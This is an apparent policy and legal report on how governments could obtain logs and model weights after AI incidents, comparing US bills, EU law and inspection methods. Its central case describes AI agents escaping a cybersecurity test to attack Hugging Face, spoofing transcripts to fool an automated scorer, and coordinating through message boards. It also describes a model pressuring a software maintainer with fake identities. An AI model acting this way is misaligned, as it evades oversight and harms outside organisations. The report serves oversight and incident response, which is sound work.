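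The broad reading therefore seems more sensible, but the bill should make this explicit. The department could settle the question by rule, since it must update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Even under the broad reading, a company that kept all its models to itself and sold nothing would not be a covered entity.

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this difficulty. It refers repeatedly to internal use and has no general exclusion for testing. Its only exclusion for evaluations covers deception that the developer designed the evaluation to elicit. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models exploited software flaws, so the exclusion would probably not cover falsified transcripts. In any case, agents that broke out of a test and into another company's systems would seem to be a clear example of loss of control, although the bill does not define the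 term.

### When would officials have heard about it?

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. If its reporting duties had started that day, a report would have been due on 23 July under the FRONTIER Act and on 4 August under the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have given the government earlier notice.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting period might have started much sooner, though, because a reasonable belief is enough to start it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet against the rules. If that was loss of control, a report to Commerce would have been due about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in on one of OpenAI's servers. If they had recognised that agents were responsible, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before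 the agents began attacking Hugging Face.

This is the best argument for a broad definition of loss of control, but that definition would also be the hardest part of the bill to apply. OpenAI's teams each knew part of what had happened, and the bill does not explain whether a company "learns" something when one team sees it or only when a manager understands its importance. A company could report every odd thing an agent does because of this uncertainty. Regulations could help, for instance by specifying that unauthorised internet access during a cybersecurity test is reportable.

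### Could the evidence disappear first?

Evidence could easily disappear before the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve it. The duty would begin only after the Secretary had learned of the incident, consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determined that an incident had occurred, and issued a stop order.

If a company in OpenAI's position had deleted its logs after 30 days, its records from 27 June, when on-call staff learned that agents were scanning the internal network, would have been gone by 27 July. If it had filed its report on the last permitted day, 4 August, and the department had taken a week to consult and issue an order, the records from the first day of the attack would have been gone too. The department could have acted sooner, after reading the news in July, but it could not have saved records already deleted by then.

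A stop order might not protect the most useful records even if it came in time. The bill requires a company to preserve "the model weights and telemetry" but does not define telemetry. The agents' instructions, written reasoning and messages to one another are better described as logs than as telemetry. A cautious company would keep them anyway, but a company that wanted to delete them could argue that the bill does not cover them.

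A subpoena would give records some protection, because federal law makes it a crime to destroy them in order to obstruct an investigation. But the law requires intent, so a company that merely forgot to switch off automatic deletion may not have broken it. The simplest remedy would be to require a company to preserve logs, weights and telemetry as soon as it suspects an incident, without waiting for an order. Officials could decide later what they needed to see. Storage would cost money, and some users' conversations would be kept for longer, but a time limit would reduce both problems.

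The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent duty. It requires very large developers and their assessors to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but that only protects records an assessor has already used. Neither bill would have prevented OpenAI from wiping the agents' first message board when it rebuilt a server in early July, because nobody had yet recognised that the board was relevant to the later attack.

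### Who could examine a smaller developer?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could require an assessment after an incident only if the developer was very large. A laboratory that earned $4 billion and spent $8 billion on AI over three years would be too small. It would have to report an incident within 72 hours, but nobody could use the assessment clause to make it admit an assessor. The Under Secretary could tell a licensed assessor to prepare a report, but the laboratory would not have to give the assessor any access.

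That laboratory would still count as a "large" developer, which means having more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period. The bill requires only large developers to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor gets broad access to records, staff and systems, but its task is to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. The bill does not let officials order an additional audit after an incident.

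The bill also makes the gap difficult to close, because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a small company found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, officials would have to ask Congress to change the law. The AI Kill Switch Act handles this better because it lets Homeland Security broaden or narrow the Act's definitions after considering a system's capabilities and the burden on small businesses.

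A power to order one assessment after a reported incident could apply to every frontier developer without subjecting them all to continuous supervision. There are good reasons to exempt small developers from assessments every six months, which would be expensive and occupy staff they need for other work. Those reasons are much weaker when a company has just lost control of a model, because the danger from a stolen or escaped model does not depend on its developer's revenue.

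### A stop order with a deadline

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, lasting at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would need to make a written finding with a factual basis.

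The department would therefore have about six weeks to build its case, without a subpoena under the same law. The department could have less time if the developer immediately asked for an expedited hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. If the department had published relevant testing methods, it would also have to apply them to the case before making the finding, which might be impossible without access to the model.

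A developer might stay silent until the order lapsed, because the Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts were materially different. But most companies would not want to lose an important model for 45 days. An order must state the conditions for lifting it, and Commerce could set conditions that the developer could meet only by producing test results or letting outsiders examine its safeguards. The stop order would then work partly as an information power, much as the export restriction on Anthropic did in June, but with a time limit and a hearing. It could also pressure a company over a prototype with no customers, because it could halt the company's own research.

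Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent officials from using export controls for that purpose and then bargaining for information. It might also undermine the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could argue that a shutdown order from Homeland Security was unenforceable because the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8.

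The restriction would not seem to affect the government's other powers to ask questions. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would still let officials demand records while a stop order was in force, if Congress had renewed the Act and the courts accepted its use against an AI developer. Combining the two bills would be more dependable than relying on Section 705, because the FRONTIER Act has the broader definition of an incident, faster reporting and technically capable assessors, while the AI Kill Switch Act has the subpoena power.

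### Other American proposals

Representative Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the AI Kill Switch Act, had already introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June. The bill would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast.

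The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to take part. The department could ask them for source code, training data and model weights. The programme would be routine rather than a response to a crisis, but it would give officials a direct right to obtain the model, which neither House bill expressly offers. Like the House bills, this bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

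California may act sooner. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The plan would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Testing during development could reveal problems in a prototype that a company never intended to release. How useful the testing would be to officials in a crisis would depend on whether testers had to give the state their raw results.

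The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

Congress could restrict what California requires of AI developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. States could still get some information, because their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports, but states could not demand anything the federal government had decided not to request.

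Trahan has since changed her approach. On 19 November she released a summary of an updated bill that would override weaker state laws but keep those that offer more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast. The full text had not appeared by late November, so it is unclear whether the update also adds a subpoena power or a duty to preserve evidence.

### Britain

British proposals for emergency powers over AI are older than the House bills. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made one in September 2025. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, each later sought to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government rejected their amendments.

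That bill updates regulations from 2018 that let regulators demand information from, and inspect, companies that run essential services such as energy and transport. It was not designed for AI developers. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would extend the regulations to data centres. It would also require companies to give notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

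If a model escaped onto rented computers in Britain, a regulator might be able to use these rules to obtain telemetry from the data centre. But training a frontier model does not by itself make a company the operator of an essential service, so the regulator would need another legal basis to demand the developer's logs and evaluation results or to question its staff.

In September 2026 ministers were exploring new powers, but Britain's AI Security Institute still relies on voluntary access.

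## How could investigators examine logs and model weights without making theft easier?

Investigators can usually establish what an AI agent did by reading its logs, without a copy of the model. The weights are more useful for studying what the model might do in future, and investigators can do much of that work while the weights stay on the developer's machines. An authority with a right to ask for weights, as the European Commission has under Article 92 of the AI Act, should therefore consider carefully before taking a copy away.

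### What each level of access shows

Black-box access, the shallowest kind, lets an investigator send questions to a model and see only its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of current outside evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much, because the answers show how the system would behave in practice.

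That is true only of the version and settings that the investigator queries. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the Hugging Face attack ran with fewer safeguards than the commercial version. Someone who tested the public product in July might have failed to reproduce the behaviour and wrongly concluded that the model was harmless. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also notes that outsiders can use black-box access to extract training data or train an imitation of the model.

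Investigators can use logs to reconstruct what happened. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an incident into flaws in how the developer built the system, conditions the agent encountered (such as a malicious web page), and errors in how the agent handled its task. Of the activity logs they list, only the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and the attached timestamps and identifiers can help identify all three kinds of cause. The user's instructions can help identify only the conditions. An investigator who can get just one kind of record quickly should therefore ask for complete transcripts, including the reasoning.

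The Hugging Face attack showed why the agents' reasoning matters. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, the transcript recorded an instruction to print "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". The agents discussed the trick openly in their reasoning, however, and seemed to assume that the automated scorer would not read it.

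An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might be more careful about what it wrote. Investigators therefore also need a record the agent could not alter, such as network telemetry from a separate system, to compare with the transcript.

Running a model without its safeguards shows what it can do. In July 2026, Britain's AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, it invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

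AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, so querying the commercial products would probably not have revealed this behaviour. But AISI had given the agents open internet access, and its test became a security incident. Investigators who rerun an agent that has escaped need a stricter environment than the one it escaped from.

The deepest level of access lets investigators inspect a model's internal workings or retrain it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that rigorous audits require more than asking a model questions and reading its answers. By retraining a model, for example, investigators can test whether its developer removed a dangerous ability or only trained the model to refuse requests for it.

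The clearest evidence for deep access comes from an experiment that Goyal and colleagues describe, in which teams of auditors looked for an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model from outside did not. The training data may have helped the successful team, so the experiment does not show that the weights alone would have been enough.

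Goyal and colleagues ran their own tests on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which are small compared with frontier models. They trained detectors to recognise when a model was lying, and varied how much of the model's internal activity the detectors had access to. Access to one internal layer was crucial, but further layers added little. Deeper access did not always help detectors recognise kinds of lies that were absent from their training, but larger detectors still did better than smaller ones.

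If this holds for frontier models, an authority could accept a partial view of a model's internals in return for more queries and more computing power. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers build special interfaces for investigators, which can expose internal activity without moving the weights.

### Which records must already exist?

Investigators cannot obtain records that were never kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs by default, including filter logs, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers. Developers should also record what changed in each new version of a model. To rerun an incident, investigators need the model's settings, such as the random seed, which determines the chance element in its answers. They may also need the state of the tools the agent used, such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after a purchase.

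AI companies delete some customers' logs much sooner than Anthropic's 2025 default of 30 days. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) cites a "no-logging" option from Google that kept records for 72 hours. A report filed at the end of New York's 72-hour deadline could arrive just as the first of those logs was deleted.

Ezell and colleagues would restrict who can have agreements that the developer will store nothing. They also suggest storing logs longer when an agent does something risky, such as making financial decisions or using a customer's accounts. This seems better than keeping everything for years, which would expose many private conversations for the sake of a few investigations.

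Developers have less reason to delete records of their own tests, because these usually contain no customer data. When Anthropic searched its test runs in July, it still had at least some transcripts from April.

Even when a developer keeps transcripts, they may lack details that investigators need. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated these times, then checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' workspaces had restarted and erased recent records. A developer could prevent both problems by sending each action, with its time, to storage that agents cannot reach.

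### Why is it dangerous to copy the weights?

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. That is 16 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 billion bits per second could transmit it in about 27 minutes.

A thief may be able to compress the file first, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how much easier this makes theft. The lower rows of this table show the effect of storing each parameter in one byte or half a byte, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

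| Size of the copy | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second | With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 200 days |
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 100 days |
| 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 50 days |

A company cannot recall stolen weights or disable them as it could a stolen password. The thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass copies on.

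The last column illustrates a defence called egress limiting, which caps the amount of data that can leave a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that by any method. Anthropic uses this defence, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would enforce the cap in hardware, so that it still worked if nobody noticed the theft. If officials ordered a developer to send them the weights over a network, the developer would have to lift the cap. A courier could carry the weights on an encrypted drive instead, but someone could steal the drive.

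Logs are much smaller than model weights. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at four bytes each, the collection totaled about 26 gigabytes, just over 1% of the size of the weights in the example. A developer could release that much in three days under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, and sooner if it compressed the text.

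But developers could accidentally lose evidence by enforcing such limits. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area. Investigators could then examine that reasoning only if the developer had stored it inside the area.

Logs can also help criminals. Transcripts of the July attack would contain stolen credentials and working attack methods, so officials should make sure the victims have replaced the credentials before the transcripts circulate. Investigators who read code and internal documents may also learn how a company trains its models. RAND, a research organisation, points out that this knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

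### Four ways to inspect a model

METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI is the best public example of inspection at a company. Nobody had to move any weights, but the researchers depended on OpenAI for almost everything else. They could not retrieve data from its systems themselves. They also could not query the prototype mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

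OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could have missed agents that helped in less obvious ways. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, using a simpler test: whether the agent had used the main message board. To check that this set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

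Any inspector could use this check without trusting the company's account of how it chose the files. A legal power could also remove the limits on which questions inspectors may ask. But inspectors would still be working on the company's machines, where its staff might be able to see what interested them.

**Company staff could run the tests under supervision.** This would expose the logs and weights the least and is probably the quickest option to arrange. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale. The message board's storage held about 18.8 million entries that were not in the researchers' dataset, and an OpenAI researcher helped them confirm that these did not look like messages between agents.

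A company that runs tests for investigators could run the wrong test or report the wrong result. Goyal and colleagues studied one such case, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive in detecting the substitution, although the experiments used small classifiers, not language models. A supervisor could make cheating harder by choosing the inputs at the last moment and watching staff enter them. The supervisor should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. These precautions suit a narrow question, such as whether a model will repeat a particular action, but are less useful to an investigator who does not yet know what to ask.

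Investigators could test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The developer loads its weights, the investigator loads the test questions, and both approve the code that will run. The enclave then releases the results with a certificate proving that it ran only that code.

AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology, have tried this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic could not see AISI's biology questions and AISI could not see Anthropic's weights. Anthropic could see the code that fed the questions to the model. The test took less than two hours once both sides had loaded their material.

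In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away, and said it was unclear how well existing chips would resist a determined attacker. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reported in November that the designers of a test had used an enclave to evaluate a frontier-class commercial model, which it describes as a first. The main bottlenecks were legal agreements and code review, not computing. The largest models will need enclaves that span many machines.

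An authority that began negotiating those agreements after an incident could lose weeks. It would do better to settle the contract and review the code in advance, perhaps through a trial like the small secure-computing pilot that the think tank IAPS recommends in *After Mythos*. Even then, an enclave is better for running a known test than for exploring. METR and Redwood substantially revised their account after each return visit to OpenAI. An enclave would have made that work awkward, because both sides would have had to approve new code whenever an answer raised another question. Investigators would also have to check, for example with a fingerprint, that the weights in the enclave belonged to the model involved in the incident.

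**Keeping a copy in a government facility** gives investigators the most independence. They could retrain the model, study its internals for months and keep the company from seeing what they did. It also creates a second target for thieves, and the government needs expensive hardware to use the copy. Loading a 2-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take more memory.

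The copy could be more or less safe than the original, depending on the facility that holds it. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of security for model weights in 2024. The third is meant to withstand attacks by organised criminals and insiders, and the fifth a top-priority operation by a hostile state. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were between the second and third levels, with some perhaps approaching the fourth. An intelligence agency might do better, but a newly created AI regulator almost certainly would not. AISI's experience in July also shows that a capable government laboratory can lose control of what a model does during a test.

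For most incidents, investigators should take the logs away, inspect everything else at the company, and have its staff run a few supervised tests. The government should take a copy of the model weights only as a last resort.

### The first 72 hours

Suppose an alert at 9 a.m. on Monday shows that an agent has left a cybersecurity test and logged in to another company's server. The agent runs on an unreleased model with one trillion parameters. The developer phones an authority that can legally demand records.

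| Time since the alert | What to preserve | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Disks and memory of the affected machines, and all logs due for automatic deletion | Confirmation that the tests have stopped, and the names of any outside systems the agent reached |
| 1 to 6 hours | Files the agent left on outside services, and the records of victims and cloud providers | Credentials, accounts and server addresses the agent used, and the amount of data it sent out |
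| 6 to 24 hours | The model version, its settings and its scaffolding | Full transcripts of the runs involved, with reasoning, and network telemetry for the same period |
| 24 to 48 hours | Records of earlier runs of the same test | Transcripts of other agents with similar access, and a random sample to check that nothing is missing |
| 48 to 72 hours | Every stored version of the weights, in place | A list of those versions with their fingerprints, and one or two supervised tests if the logs leave an urgent question |

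The developer has to contain the agent without destroying the evidence. AISI ended all its test runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of its alert on 28 July. Isolating a machine preserves the evidence on it, but rebuilding it, as OpenAI began to do on 20 July, erases anything that responders have not copied. The authority should use its first phone call to tell the developer to preserve the evidence, because the law may not require this early enough. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would not require preservation until officials had issued a stop order.

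Responders should also move their copies of the evidence to storage that no agent can reach, because agents could use anything left in place. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found material for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used it to regain administrator access.

The first request should be short because the most urgent task is to warn victims. The credentials, server name and storage account that linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's would fit on one page. Officials could send such details to possible victims by Monday afternoon, long before anyone had read the transcripts.

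Investigators will need AI to read the logs because there will be so many records. Fortune reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the July attack, most of which failed. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had analysed the attack largely with its own AI. METR and Redwood mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI also had to switch off its cyber filters before the model could do the work properly. An authority could avoid some of these problems by arranging in advance to use another developer's model on machines that keep the logs secure.

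Investigators should widen the search on the second day even if the first agent's behaviour seems fully explained. AISI's alert concerned one run, but when staff reviewed all 122 runs, they found unauthorised actions in nine others. Investigators can also use the wider search to check whether agents left instructions for one another, as they did in both the AISI and OpenAI cases.

Investigators can wait to study why training produced the behaviour, retrain the model, or examine its internals closely. This work takes weeks, and they can still do it later if the company has preserved the weights. METR and Redwood gave preliminary answers to all seven of their questions without querying the prototype.

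Investigators need an inventory of the weights more urgently than a copy. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the prototype's model family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version that was still running. If officials had taken a copy on the first day, they would have had a dangerous file to guard and would still not have known about that version.

Telemetry is the first thing to examine, even if the agent could have stolen the weights. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry at most 270 gigabytes in six hours, which is about 14% of the full model but more than half of the smallest version in the table. At 10 gigabits per second, the agent could have sent the full model 13 times. Records of outbound traffic would show which of these cases officials were dealing with.

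If investigators found a suspicious file on a rented server, they could compare its fingerprint with the developer's list. The fingerprints would not match if a thief had compressed or altered the weights, and the developer's staff would then have to compare the file itself with the original under supervision. Officials would need their own copy of the original only if the developer refused to help, had gone out of business, or could no longer keep intruders out of its systems.

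## What may companies and staff refuse, and how are their secrets protected?

A company usually cannot refuse a lawful demand for records on the grounds that they contain trade secrets. Secrecy law mostly limits what officials may do with the records afterwards. A company has better grounds for resisting a demand that is too broad or that seeks its lawyers' advice. An employee may refuse to answer questions if the answers could lead to a prosecution.

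### Trade secrets in Europe

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the European Commission and national authorities to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. They must protect the information against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Under the Commission's implementing rules, outside experts who evaluate a model have the same duties, and the Commission must consider their security arrangements before appointing them.

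Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the Act leaves this standard undefined and that companies can often obstruct regulators merely by claiming confidentiality. The first point is fair, and a company could delay by disputing whether the Commission needs every transcript from a test or only a selection.

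The second point is less convincing for frontier models. The Commission can fine a developer that withholds information. The implementing rules, which came a year after the blog post, also let it demand a justification for every document that a company calls secret. If the company gives none, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. Even when a claim is valid, the Commission may disclose the document if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but the company has a week to object, and the Commission must then wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

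As written, those rules cover only documents the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. OpenAI and Anthropic answered its questions before it opened any such proceedings, so Article 78 is the main protection for their answers.

The rules also protect each company's secrets from other companies. If the Commission proposed to fine OpenAI over the July attack, OpenAI could ask to see the evidence, which might include Hugging Face's server records. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom OpenAI had named in advance could read the unredacted version, and they could not show it to OpenAI's staff.

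In one case, EU law lets secrecy limit what an authority can obtain. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national authorities access to the source code of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, only if they need it to check compliance and have already found the company's documents and other tests insufficient. The Act sets no special condition for source code when the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model.

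### American disclosure law

Anyone, including a journalist or a rival developer, can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from outside the government. The Department of Justice guide to the exemption shows that courts read "commercial" broadly. In one case, judges counted a nuclear industry institute's safety reports as commercial because publishing them could affect the fortunes of its member power companies. An AI developer could make the same argument about an incident report.

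In 2019, the Supreme Court made it easier to show that information is confidential. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much individual shops received through the federal food stamp programme. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Lower courts had often required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that requirement but left open whether the government's promise is essential.

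Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, would have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He warned that a tool for examining how government deals with business "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". His concern applies well to AI incidents, since a developer might hide an agent's break-in only to avoid embarrassment, and the motive would not matter under the majority's test. A separate requirement that Congress added to the Act in 2016 may help, because agencies must foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold a record. But the Department of Justice guide reports that courts disagree about what counts as harm. Some look for commercial harm, while one federal court in California has accepted the loss of privacy as enough.

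The exemption may not cover the government's own test results. In 1969, a federal court ruled that the results of tests government staff had run on hearing aids did not come from the manufacturers, who had supplied only the devices. If CAISI tested a model on its own computers, someone could argue the same about the model's scores. Other courts have protected official documents that repeat or closely reflect a company's information, so a report that described the developer's safeguards would be safer from disclosure than a list of results alone. CAISI might also be able to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for classified information.

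The U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or "style of work" unless the law authorises it. Offenders face up to a year in prison and must lose their jobs. Prosecutors must prove that the employee knew that law or official policy forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, so a careless leak might go unpunished.

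The U.S. Code applies this rule to federal staff and a few other groups but does not mention ordinary contractors, so a safety institute that hired outside researchers to read an agent's logs would need to bind them by contract. Before 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Trade Secrets Act forbids agencies to release anything that the fourth exemption covers. The Supreme Court has since widened the exemption, and it is unclear whether the Act's criminal ban widened with it. Officials may therefore be free to publish some information that they are entitled to withhold.

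### Confidentiality in the two House bills

Both House bills add protections to existing law, but neither sets out a complete system.

| Question | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public obtain what a company submits? | Authorities must keep secrets confidential | No, under federal, state, local or tribal records laws | Not assessors' reports or supporting materials, but incident reports depend on existing law |
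| Which officials can read it? | Those who apply the Act, under a duty of confidentiality | The bill sets no limit | For incident reports, only staff with a specific need to know |
| When must officials delete it? | When they no longer need it | The bill sets no rule | The bill sets no rule |
| Can they share it with foreign regulators? | Yes, under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality | The bill does not mention it | The bill does not mention it |

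The AI Kill Switch Act protects only non-public information that a "covered entity" submits. Its subpoena power also covers other parties, so a cloud provider that handed over telemetry, or a victim that handed over its own records, would have to rely on the fourth exemption. Congress could easily extend this protection to these parties, whose help officials may need most when a developer has lost track of a model.

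The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact the reports they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Officials who think a redaction in an assessor's report is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. The bill is less clear about the annual audit of large developers. One clause gives officials only a redacted version of the auditor's report on request, while the general rule on redactions seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the full text.

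The FRONTIER Act calls for incident reports to be sent securely to the state attorneys general who choose to receive them, but unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it does not override state public-records laws. A report that is confidential at the federal level might therefore be obtainable through a records request in a state whose law has no suitable exemption.

A hearing on a stop order under the FRONTIER Act could also expose a rival's secrets or the name of an employee who had raised the alarm, because the Secretary of Commerce must share the information behind the order, with no exception for either. The European Commission shows such material only to named outside lawyers and experts, which would be a good model for an amendment.

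Apart from the need-to-know rule for reports, neither bill restricts how agencies share information with each other. Homeland Security might pass an agent's transcripts to prosecutors, or to an intelligence agency that wanted to learn how the developer trains its models. A company that fears this will have its lawyers examine every page before releasing it, which takes time. But a strict ban on sharing would be dangerous in a crisis, when officials may need to warn dozens of victims within hours. The EU AI Act lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings despite their duty of confidentiality.

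Sharing information with foreign governments is harder. If an American developer's AI agent entered a hospital's network in France, French officials would need the server addresses and stolen credentials quickly, but would rarely need the model's source code. Congress could authorise officials to share technical warning signs immediately and require a confidentiality agreement for anything more sensitive. Without that authorisation, an American official would need authority from another law, because the Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosures that the law does not authorise.

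If officials published secrets that the government had promised by law to protect, the company might be able to claim compensation under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

### When is a demand for records too broad?

American agencies can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's permission or evidence that anyone has broken the law. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), officials checking compliance with federal wage law demanded records from newspaper publishers, who resisted. The Supreme Court ruled for the officials because Congress had authorised the inquiry, the records were relevant, and the demand was not excessive.

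In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order that required salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling against them. It accepted that an agency may investigate just to check that companies are obeying the law. The agency must have authority for the inquiry, its demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry. Courts also consider whether compliance would seriously disrupt the company's business.

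This test favours the government, but the wording of a demand still matters. Suppose that the subpoena power in the AI Kill Switch Act had been law on 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Officials might have made either of these demands:

- **Narrow:** complete transcripts and network telemetry for every agent that reached the internet during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests between 26 June and 13 July.
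- **Sweeping:** all logs from all OpenAI models for the past year, including customers' conversations.

| What a court would consider | Narrow demand | Sweeping demand |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The records concern a possible loss of control, which the bill covers | Most of the records concern ordinary use of a chatbot, which the bill does not regulate |
| Definiteness | It specifies the tests, dates and types of record | It is easy to understand but has almost no limits |
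| Relevance | The records could show what the agents did and whether the testing exclusion applied | Very few of the records would concern the attack |
| Burden | OpenAI would have to collect many long transcripts from one set of tests | OpenAI would have to copy an enormous archive and expose its customers' private conversations |

A court would probably enforce the narrow demand and cut down the sweeping one. But officials can write a narrow demand only if they know roughly what exists. On 21 July they could not have asked for the agents' first message board, because OpenAI had not told the public about it. Officials should therefore use the first subpoena to request the most urgent transcripts and an inventory of the company's log systems, recent tests and deletion schedules. They could then use the inventory to justify further demands, including one about the events of May.

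Customers' conversations raise a separate problem because customers have their own privacy rights. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. The Court has not decided whether the same reasoning protects conversations with a chatbot. A federal law on stored communications also restricts what some online services may give the government, but how far it covers AI developers is unsettled. Records of a company's own tests usually raise neither issue, which is another reason to ask for them first.

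If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, even a clearly valid one, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce it. The company can raise its objections at the hearing, and a determined company could delay compliance by weeks.

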